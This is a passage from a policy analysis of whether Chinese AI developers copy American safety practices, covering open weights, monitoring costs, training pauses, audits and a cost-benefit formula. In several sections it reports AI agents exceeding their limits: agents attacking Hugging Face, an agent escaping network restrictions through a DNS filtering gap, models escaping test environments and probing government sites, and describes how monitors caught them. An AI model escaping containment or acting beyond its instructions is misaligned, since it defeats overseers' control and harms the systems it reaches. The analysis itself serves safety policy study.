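Labelling is also the most promising case of Chinese influence abroad, but the evidence does not establish it. China's labelling rule of January 2023 came six months before American companies promised the White House they would develop watermarks, and the EU's labelling duties began to apply only in August 2026. However, the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 that people disclose deepfakes, nine months before China published the first draft of its rule. All three could also have been responding to the same technology, which was making convincing fakes easy to produce everywhere.

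Rules on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, are a newer possible example of American influence. China published draft rules in December 2025 and final ones in April 2026, with strict protections for children. Scientific American (2025) described the draft as part of a Chinese effort to shape AI regulation around the world. That was a forecast, and Governor Newsom had already signed a Californian law on companion chatbots in October 2025, two months before the Chinese draft. The Californian law could have influenced China's rules, but reports of chatbots harming young users had spread widely by then and could have prompted both governments to act.

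## What slows, blocks or reverses the spread?

Much American safety practice assumes that a company keeps its models on its own servers, and many Chinese commentators see American safety appeals as an attempt to hold China back. Both are bigger obstacles than ignorance, because Chinese developers can read most of what American companies publish about safety.

### Open weights

A company that runs a model only on its own computers can filter requests, close accounts and fix a fault the next day. If testers discovered, a month after release, a trick that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, Anthropic could block it for every Claude user at once. DeepSeek could block it on its own service, but downloaded copies would remain vulnerable. Copying American filters and account checks would therefore do much less to protect the public from an open-weight model.

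Restricting downloads would protect people better, but the developer would lose users. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models account for 41% of its downloads, more than American models. Other developers have built over 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series alone. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that Chinese companies were trying several ways to make money from this popularity, and that none was sure to last. A company with many users and uncertain income has a lot to lose from a delay, because its users can download a competitor's model instead.

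Still, open weights rule out only some safety practices. Testing for dangerous capabilities matters more for an open-weight model, since the developer has only one chance to get the release decision right. DeepSeek's policy shows that a company can restrict its riskiest weights without giving up on openness. According to Liu, DeepSeek still argues that open weights help research, transparency and society's defences, and says it wrote the policy to keep those benefits while managing the risks.

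### Staff, computing power and evaluators

Some American practices are expensive. OpenAI widened its monitoring of models in training and testing after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. In the most serious cases, the system alerts staff, who should stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

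OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. If that work takes up 30% of a company's computing power, monitoring would use another 6% of the company's total. A smaller company would need a similar percentage, but Chinese developers have less computing power to spare because of American chip export controls.

Staffing is harder to scale down, because people have to build the detectors, secure the test environments and answer alarms at night. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article on the American incidents in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after its own models got out of test environments. A start-up with a few hundred employees could not move that many engineers without stopping much of its other work.

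Chinese developers also seem to have few outside evaluators to choose from. Besides Concordia AI and the two firms that tested Tencent's Hy4, hardly any others are known to have examined a leading Chinese model at its developer's request. An evaluator with few potential clients may hesitate to offend one of them.

Free software such as Britain's Inspect lowers these costs, and once a model's weights are public, outsiders can test it without the developer's help. The Straits Times reports that under Chinese standards, security researchers would test and audit open models. Alibaba and Tencent are large and rich, so limited resources can't explain why they have not published safety policies. A lack of pressure or commercial reward is more likely to be the obstacle for them.

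### The slowdowns of autumn 2026

OpenAI slowed down first, announcing in August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It had early evidence that its Astra model might be capable of "critical" cyberattacks, and it also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

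On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Three days later it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

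Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model, and in early December it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successor.

No leading Chinese developer appears to have announced a pause in training in response. DeepSeek and MiniMax restricted what they release, which lets them keep training at full speed. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in late September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

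### How China reads American safety appeals

Amodei's September essay gave Chinese critics much to object to. He asked the industry to slow down, but he also supported chip export controls on China and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). He predicted that such measures would widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years.

In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called it contradictory for Amodei to want China's cooperation on the pace of AI while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Tsinghua is the hub of CnAISDA, so such suspicion may also affect the people who would handle cooperation with foreign safety institutes.

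A few days later, the newspaper extended the criticism to safety practices. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told Global Times that stricter testing and outside audits would slow competitors more than the leaders, who can afford them. The newspaper also noted that the essay had appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to go public. Some Americans were just as suspicious. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

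Chinese officials who distrust American safety proposals have some reason to expect the next one to come with new restrictions. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, American concern about AI misuse in general turned into concern about China in particular, and then into the October 2022 export controls.

On 6 December, Amodei wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought the chances of China joining were "very low" but that it was worth trying. He considered a global slowdown more realistic, with democracies constraining China through security and export controls, and China limiting its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party.

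The state-run *Global Times* responded two days later in the article by Ma that described MiniMax's restrictions on M4. The article praised Chinese companies for balancing innovation and security. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said that constraints must accompany growing capabilities and that the new restrictions showed the companies were acting responsibly. He also accused Amodei of using safety as a tool in a zero-sum contest. An editorial in the newspaper attributed Amodei's call for a global slowdown to self-interest.

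These articles are better evidence of what the Chinese state wants foreigners to hear than of what Chinese engineers think. Even so, the critics mostly attacked Amodei's motives and the restrictions on China, and few denied the dangers. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that companies gain from making AI sound dangerous, but that the long-term risks should be taken seriously. The Foreign Ministry objected to "fear-mongering" and confrontation, while the government's own AI safety framework describes models that escape human control.

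### Adoption under a Chinese name

Chinese media can welcome a practice while attacking the Americans who use it, as the December article does. MiniMax restricted M4's most dangerous skills much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos, but Ma presented the restriction as the Chinese industry's own initiative and did not mention the precedent.

A company or institute can present a foreign practice as Chinese. It keeps the core requirement, such as committee approval for a risky release, but bases it on a Chinese authority, perhaps the national regulation on ethics committees or Xi's statement in July that AI should "always remain under human control". It describes the aim as balancing development with security and leaves out the foreign source. Officials can then support the practice without seeming to follow the United States.

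Giving a practice a new identity can also change it, as when MiniMax kept M4's restricted skills within China. Engineers may miss later improvements to the original if their rulebook no longer cites it. But a company that had to credit Anthropic might not adopt the practice at all.

### Would China exploit American restraint?

Trump is the most prominent proponent of the argument that slowing down would let China pull ahead. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Amodei accepts part of the argument. In a ChinaTalk interview in early 2025, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down.

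The argument is that a pause in training by American companies would shrink their lead without making Chinese models safer. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and stop training for six. If Chinese companies continue at their usual speed, the lead shrinks to two months. Chinese companies have no reason to stop as well, because they gain ground only by continuing.

Amodei suggested in response that if export controls put America two years ahead of China, it could use perhaps six months of that lead to make its models safe. This could work, but it makes the political obstacle worse, because the more American safety depends on holding China back, the more reason Chinese readers have to treat safety and holding China back as the same project.

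Chinese companies may also depend partly on American progress. The United States accuses them of distilling American models on an industrial scale, an accusation China's commerce ministry calls groundless. If it is even partly true, an American pause would deprive Chinese developers of new models to learn from. They would still narrow the gap, but by less than six months.

The argument also applies much more to pauses than to other safety practices:

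| Practice | Cost in speed | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and published policies | Some staff time | Very little |
| Monitoring | About 20% more computing power for the monitored work, at OpenAI | A small advantage |
| Delaying one release | Lost sales, though training can continue | Customers |
| Waiting before using a model for research | 14 days per model, at Anthropic | Up to two weeks per model |
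| Pausing training | All progress on the affected models | Up to the length of the pause |

Even the 14-day wait causes fairly little delay. If Anthropic built four models a year, each helping to make the next, and all progress stopped during each wait, it would lose 56 days, or about 15% of the year. The real loss would be smaller because staff could do other work while they waited.

Trump's argument is therefore a strong objection to a long pause by one country but a weak one to testing, monitoring and incident reporting. Testing is not completely separate from pausing, however, because a test that reveals a dangerous ability protects people only if the company then fixes, delays or withholds the model, and a serious enough result could require a long pause.

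### Does American retreat spread too?

If China follows American examples, it could also weaken its rules when the United States does. The United States did so in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

Chinese regulation did not loosen after Washington dropped the order. Over the following months, China established CnAISDA, brought detailed labelling rules into force and strengthened its framework on severe risks. This suggests that Chinese regulators were following their own agenda, though they might have gone further if Washington had kept the order.

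Company policies can also slow or reverse the spread, though less obviously. The "marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's riskier release. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

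Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker make sense if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, but companies may also use one another as excuses. Suppose one company's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a competitor's rate 5. The first drops to 4 because the competitor is less careful, and the competitor then drops to 3 for the same reason. OpenAI's framework guards against this by requiring the company to stay more protective than the competitor. Under that rule, the first company could drop to 6 but not to 4. DeepSeek's tiers, which also depend on other companies' models, have no such condition.

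Relaxation clauses also let Chinese practice affect American safety. If a Chinese developer releases a dangerous open-weight model, OpenAI may have grounds to weaken its own safeguards. A safer Chinese release would remove those grounds, so Americans have another reason to care about what Chinese companies do.

No Chinese developer appears to have cited the repeal or the relaxation clauses as a reason to do less. Chinese critics have focused on more visible contradictions. The *Global Times* pointed out that Anthropic was buying enormous amounts of computing power while calling for a slowdown, and that OpenAI endorsed the slowdown soon after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

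The American retreat is also only partial. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate policy, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. State and European law thus kept the largest American companies writing safety policies after the federal government lost interest in requiring them.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, if a model has "critical" cyber capabilities, the company must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have reached that level. It paused some work, added safeguards and released the model in early September. The threshold disrupted OpenAI's work, but OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. A Chinese developer could learn from this either that thresholds work or that a company can get past one within weeks.

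### Credibility after the 2026 incidents

In 2026, security incidents embarrassed American companies that had promoted safety practices. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models reached real computers during security tests. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face investigated the break-in with Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. A Chinese developer could conclude that American safeguards failed to contain OpenAI's agents and then hindered Hugging Face's investigation.

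But engineers can also learn from failures what to fix, and Chinese readers got unusually practical accounts of them. 北京商报 reported that in September an OpenAI agent escaped its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company then blocked the route at two independent points and also abandoned the training run.

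The newspaper also reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three escapes, caused by faulty network settings during tests with an outside partner. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Any developer that uses outside evaluators can learn from this to check the evaluator's network and search its own old records.

The September case is also modest evidence that monitoring works. Before the July attack, OpenAI had not monitored every training and test run in which models used tools. After it widened the monitoring, it caught the next escape within minutes. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI is the source for both accounts and the second escape was less serious. Still, a visible result like this can persuade an engineer who distrusts American executives.

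The incidents therefore probably damaged the companies' reputation more than that of their methods. TC260 included similar behaviour in its latest framework, and MiniMax strengthened its defences after M4 attacked the company's systems, though it could have learned to do so from that attack alone. DeepSeek's new approval rules would not have stopped most of the American escapes, because the rules apply only when it offers a model to the public, and those escapes happened before release, inside companies or during tests.

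## How much should a US policymaker count on China following?

A US policymaker should first ask whether a safety measure would be worth adopting even if China ignored it. If so, Chinese adoption is an added benefit. If not, the case for the measure depends on a forecast of Chinese behaviour, and the policymaker needs to know how accurate that forecast has to be.

### The calculation

Suppose Congress requires American developers to test whether their models can help with biological weapons. The law makes American models safer, but the developers spend time and money complying and may lose some customers. If Chinese developers adopt the same test, Americans benefit again, because someone could also use a Chinese model to plan an attack on an American city.

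The law may not have caused the Chinese adoption, however. To find its contribution, take the chance that Chinese developers adopt the test once the law exists, and subtract the chance that they would have adopted it anyway. Then multiply by the share of the test's protection that survives copying, and by what full Chinese adoption would be worth to Americans. In symbols:

V = D − C + (p1 − p0) × f × B

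- V is the measure's net value to the United States.
- D is its benefit at home, and C is its cost.
- p1 and p0 are the chances that China adopts it with and without the US measure. The difference between them is attributable adoption.
- f is fidelity.
- B is the benefit to the United States of full adoption in China.

Some invented numbers show how the terms work together. Let D be 10, C be 8 and B be 40. China has a 50% chance of adopting the test if the United States does and a 40% chance otherwise, and half of the protection survives copying. The Chinese part is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2, and the total is 10 − 8 + 2 = 4. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in its second row:

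| Case | At home (D − C) | Chinese part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Treating all Chinese adoption as complete and caused by the US | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Cost of 12 instead of 8 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| US law makes China 5 points less likely to adopt | 2 | −1 | 1 |

An advocate who credited the law with everything Chinese developers did would get 22, more than five times the right answer. That mistake does little harm here, because the law is worth passing either way, but it could be serious if the law's cost were 12. The law would then lose 2 at home and gain 2 from China, so it would only break even. If attributable adoption were 9 percentage points instead of 10, the law would do more harm than good, and nobody can forecast Chinese policy that precisely.

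The last row allows for backlash, since Chinese officials might reject a test they would otherwise have accepted because adopting it would look like giving in to Washington. At the original cost, the law is still worth 1 if backlash lowers the chance of Chinese adoption by five percentage points, and it breaks even at ten. In the worst case, the law would eliminate the 40% chance that China would have adopted the test without it, a loss of 0.4 × 0.5 × 40 = 8. A measure whose domestic benefit exceeds its cost by more than 8 would therefore be worth adopting however China reacted.

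In general, if D exceeds C by more than the harm from any backlash, China's response affects the size of the gain but not the decision. Otherwise, the case for the measure depends on how receptive China is.

The cost may also fall if China follows. If half of the cost of 8 is sales lost to Chinese competitors that skip the test, the cost could drop to 4 once those competitors have to run it too. But a Chinese company that only signs a pledge to test has no new expenses, so its pledge would not win those sales back. A policymaker also shouldn't count on the saving, since China may not follow.

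The formula underestimates the effect of an American measure in one respect, because it includes only the effect on whether China adopts a practice. American influence has been easier to find in the content of Chinese documents than in the decision to write them. Suppose the test China might have adopted anyway would have given only 40% of the full protection, and the American example raises this to 50%. The Chinese part is then (0.5 × 0.5 × 40) − (0.4 × 0.4 × 40) = 3.6 instead of 2.

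B varies even more between measures. *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) separates risks that each country can handle with its own laws, such as biased algorithms and privacy breaches, from those that cross borders, such as weapons design and automated cyberattacks. If China copied an American rule on biased hiring software, Chinese job applicants would benefit but Americans would gain almost nothing. B could be very large if China copied a test of whether AI models help users make biological weapons.

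But partial adoption may be worth less than it seems. If six leading Chinese developers withhold dangerous weights and a seventh releases them, criminals will use the seventh's model.

### Four measures compared

The table applies the formula to four measures. The entries are rough judgements, and the first two measures are voluntary.

| | Published evaluation methods | Published safety policies | Mandatory outside audits | A pause in training |
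|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit at home (D) | Moderate | Moderate | Large, if auditors are competent | Depends on how researchers use the time |
| Cost (C) | Low, unless the tests reveal dangerous knowledge | Low | Moderate | High, and rises with its length |
| Attributable adoption (p1 − p0) | Highest of the four | Small for having a policy, larger for its contents | Close to zero so far | Close to zero, possibly negative |
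| Fidelity (f) | High for the test itself | Uneven | Doubtful | High, if anyone can verify it |
| Benefit of full Chinese adoption (B) | Moderate | Moderate to large | Large | Very large |

Evaluation methods are the safety practice Chinese developers are most likely to adopt because of US influence, since researchers can use them without asking a minister or admitting to that influence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), in which Shanghai AI Laboratory reported its risk tests of various models, lists Inspect and RepliBench among its references. RepliBench tests whether a model could copy itself to other computers without help. Both tools come from Britain's AI safety institute, so they show that published foreign tools can reach Chinese developers, but they aren't evidence that American ones have. A new American tool may also add less because Chinese researchers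 already have these. The main limit on the benefit of adoption is that a test protects nobody if the developer ignores the result.

A company can supply that missing step by publishing a safety policy that sets out what it will do if a model fails. Publishing one takes little effort, and American customers, journalists and regulators can hold the company to it, so the benefits at home are probably enough to justify it. The Chinese commitments left this step out, though DeepSeek's later policy included a version of it.

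Mandatory audits could do more good than either, because they don't depend on a company's willingness to report its own failures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation requiring testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the access of employees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports these proposals on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much greater slowdown than Amodei does. But Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is still so weak that officials who can block a model will have to make contested judgements.

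The United States should expect little benefit from American audits spreading to China. Chinese regulators already test public chatbots and can refuse to approve them, so they have less need to copy an American approach to outside scrutiny. Even if they adopted audits for dangerous capabilities, corrupt or incompetent inspectors could remove much of the protection, as the falsified vehicle emission tests show. The case for American audits therefore has to rest almost entirely on D and C.

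#### Why a pause depends most on China

China's response matters most to the case for a pause, because much of the harm from pausing is the lead that American companies would lose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a six-month American pause would bring benefits of 20 at home and losses of 50, while a matching Chinese pause would be worth 100, with no value lost in copying. To break even, the United States would have to raise the chance of a Chinese pause by (50 − 20) / 100 = 30 percentage points.

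Nothing suggests that a US policymaker could count on China to follow a pause. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said at a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "development is paramount". But Gao also wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy, so his objection to a pause leaves room for tests and safety policies.

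A pause would also be hard to verify. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as a promising subject for joint research. Such research could, for example, produce a way to prove how much computing power went into a training run without revealing the model. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a country that helped design a verification system could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. Developing the system in public and paying people to find its flaws would reduce the risk of a hidden flaw.

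The benefit at home is just as uncertain. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei wrote that pausing made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks researchers need many years. A slowdown within the American lead could bring much of the benefit if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, only an agreement that includes China would give researchers enough time.

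Smaller slowdowns depend less on whether China follows because they give up less. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if sustained, would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing the first stage of a model's training by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, Anthropic's recent slowdowns would give Chinese companies little advantage and safety researchers little extra time.

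### Making a practice easier to copy

The terms in the Chinese part are multiplied together, so doubling either attributable adoption or fidelity doubles that part, and doubling both quadruples it. In the first example, raising attributable adoption from 10 to 20 percentage points would add 2 to the total. A step that achieves this is worth taking only if its downsides for the United States, including any help it gives Chinese developers in building more dangerous models, add up to less than 2.

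The easiest step is to publish methods that others can use. If an American developer only promises to test for cyberattack skills, a Chinese engineer has to invent the test. If the developer also publishes the code, the scoring rules and the results for a few known models, the engineer can check within days whether the test works on a Chinese model. This should make Chinese developers more likely to adopt the test and to run it as designed.

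Published tests have two drawbacks. Developers can train a model to pass them, which makes the results less informative in both countries. The tests may also show people how to build the ability they are meant to detect. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests that Americans should probably want even adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. That is a sensible starting point, but it matters which capability improves. A model that is 2% better at most office tasks poses very little threat, while the same improvement in designing pathogens might outweigh the gain in safety. Developers could publish the procedure and scoring rules but keep the most dangerous questions private, though the published version would then be less faithful to the full test.

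Translation into Chinese costs even less and can prevent misunderstandings. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Unless the translator spells out the risks, a rule about keeping a model from harming people could be read as a rule about protecting a company's data. A Chinese organisation such as Concordia AI will usually be a better translator than the US government, though it may drop or rewrite parts it dislikes.

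Some practices need direct contact between specialists to spread, as reactor regulation did. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Sheehan suggests using it to share emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities, and leaving less sensitive subjects to unofficial meetings. Researchers already have ties to build on. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety.

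Bucknall and colleagues also describe what such contact could cost:

- Safety research can make all models more capable. Training on human feedback, for instance, made models safer but also improved their performance.
- One side may gain more capability than the other.
- The work may expose secrets. To estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack could do to a power grid, researchers may need to know where the grid is weak.
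- A participant may misuse shared resources or plant a hidden flaw in jointly built software.

They conclude that sharing evaluations is riskier than agreeing on protocols, which mostly record what both sides already know. Chinese researchers seem more willing to copy evaluation methods than other practices, but detailed exchanges about those methods carry some of the greatest risks. Publishing the less sensitive methods avoids some of that risk, because US officials can review a document before its release more easily than they can supervise a conversation.

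The US government also discourages contact it might want. In March 2025 it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. The list doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but Elmgren and colleagues point out that its limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI, so researchers are likely to avoid contact. The government could raise attributable adoption with little effort by stating which conversations about safety are legal.

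International standards can help when Chinese officials would be embarrassed to adopt an American one. A Chinese ministry can adopt a global definition of an "AI incident" without following Washington, and both countries could then compare their reports. Developers could also agree on how to protect model weights while keeping their own defences secret. But countries and companies may exploit standards for their own benefit. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has used this requirement as a pretext to impose on foreign companies telecommunications standards that Chinese interests had largely pushed through. They consider such misuse the exception. Delay may be a bigger problem in frontier AI, because negotiators could spend years agreeing on a test that new models make obsolete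 in months.

### The debate over leading by example

Amodei has the most developed theory of leading by example. He says that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" works partly through recruitment. When people take a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can create similar pressure, and the effect is stronger when the leading company sets the example.

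This mechanism is plausible in San Francisco, where companies compete for the same engineers, but it is much weaker between the US and China. Few people choose between jobs at Anthropic and DeepSeek, and many of DeepSeek's users care more about price than safety. Amodei doesn't claim that the mechanism will work on China. His September plan starts with a step Anthropic could take alone, which is giving outside evaluators access to its work. It then moves to coordination among democracies, and finally to coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic could therefore benefit from the first step even if the last one failed.

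Anthropic relies more on power than on example to influence China. In its scenarios for 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules and norms. On this view, an American measure that gives up much of the lead could also reduce American influence over what China does next. Organisations often copy whoever seems most successful, but the chip restrictions that protect the American lead also increase Chinese distrust.

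Singer hoped in January 2025 that companies in both countries could provide "temporary scaffolding" for AI governance until their governments built something permanent. The idea was attractive because companies could agree on good practice while diplomats made no progress. It has had limited success, since the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledges did not publish the promised policies on time.

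Lifland wants the United States to set a much more demanding example by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach a deal on a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing to China.

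The plan to resume makes this proposal less reckless than an open-ended pause. In the invented example of a six-month pause, stopping for only two months would cut both the domestic benefit and the harm to about a third. The United States would then need to raise the chance of a Chinese pause by only about 10 percentage points. The actual harm may not shrink in proportion, because American companies might not recover lost ground quickly. The pause would also fail to persuade Chinese leaders that the danger is real if they saw it as a way to contain China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported for the state-run *Global Times* that Chinese experts saw both American calls to slow down and American refusals to stop that way.

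Leading Republicans reject a pause for the opposite reason, that China would take advantage of it. Qi quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. The first claim is a serious argument about C, but it doesn't support the second, because tests and audits don't require a company to stop its research.

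*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that the United States has less to lose from regulation than Johnson thinks. It notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so any lead the United States gained by deregulating would soon disappear. Abiri adds that well-designed rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD.

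If a lead lasts only months, the United States gains little by giving up safety to extend it, but this argument is weaker than it looks because a delay of a few months could also be enough to lose the lead. If rivals can still copy AI advances within a year, a short delay does little harm. If AI soon speeds up its own development dramatically, as Amodei fears, a few months could decide who controls the most powerful systems, and both slowing down and racing would be much riskier.

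Tse (2025), the founder of Concordia AI, criticises the argument that the United States needn't care about AI safety because China doesn't. Tse advises Chinese developers and so has an interest in showing that China takes safety seriously. But the argument Tse criticises would fail even with no chance of Chinese adoption, because p1 and p0 would both be zero and the original example would still be worth 2.

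Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", comes closest to this way of thinking. Sheehan expects each country to reduce risks whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its own security, and treats binding agreements as a bonus. Sheehan also thinks that China's policy community readily learns from good American ideas, and that Americans should be willing to learn from China's experience of registering and testing models. Each country could then improve the other's safety practice without making its own efforts conditional on the other's.

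Dialogue could also help even if neither side copies the other's practices. When officials know nothing about a rival's safeguards, they tend to assume that it has none and that they must race. Sheehan argues that Americans can't simply believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk seriously, but can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the Chinese side has thought hard about it. If such conversations made American politicians less afraid of a reckless rival, US safety measures would become easier to pass.

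Sheehan opposes offering China looser chip controls in return for doing more on safety. Such a deal might make China more likely to adopt a practice, but it would give the Chinese side little reason to do it well. Developers who test their models only so that their country can buy chips have an incentive to run the easiest tests and stop looking for problems once the models pass.
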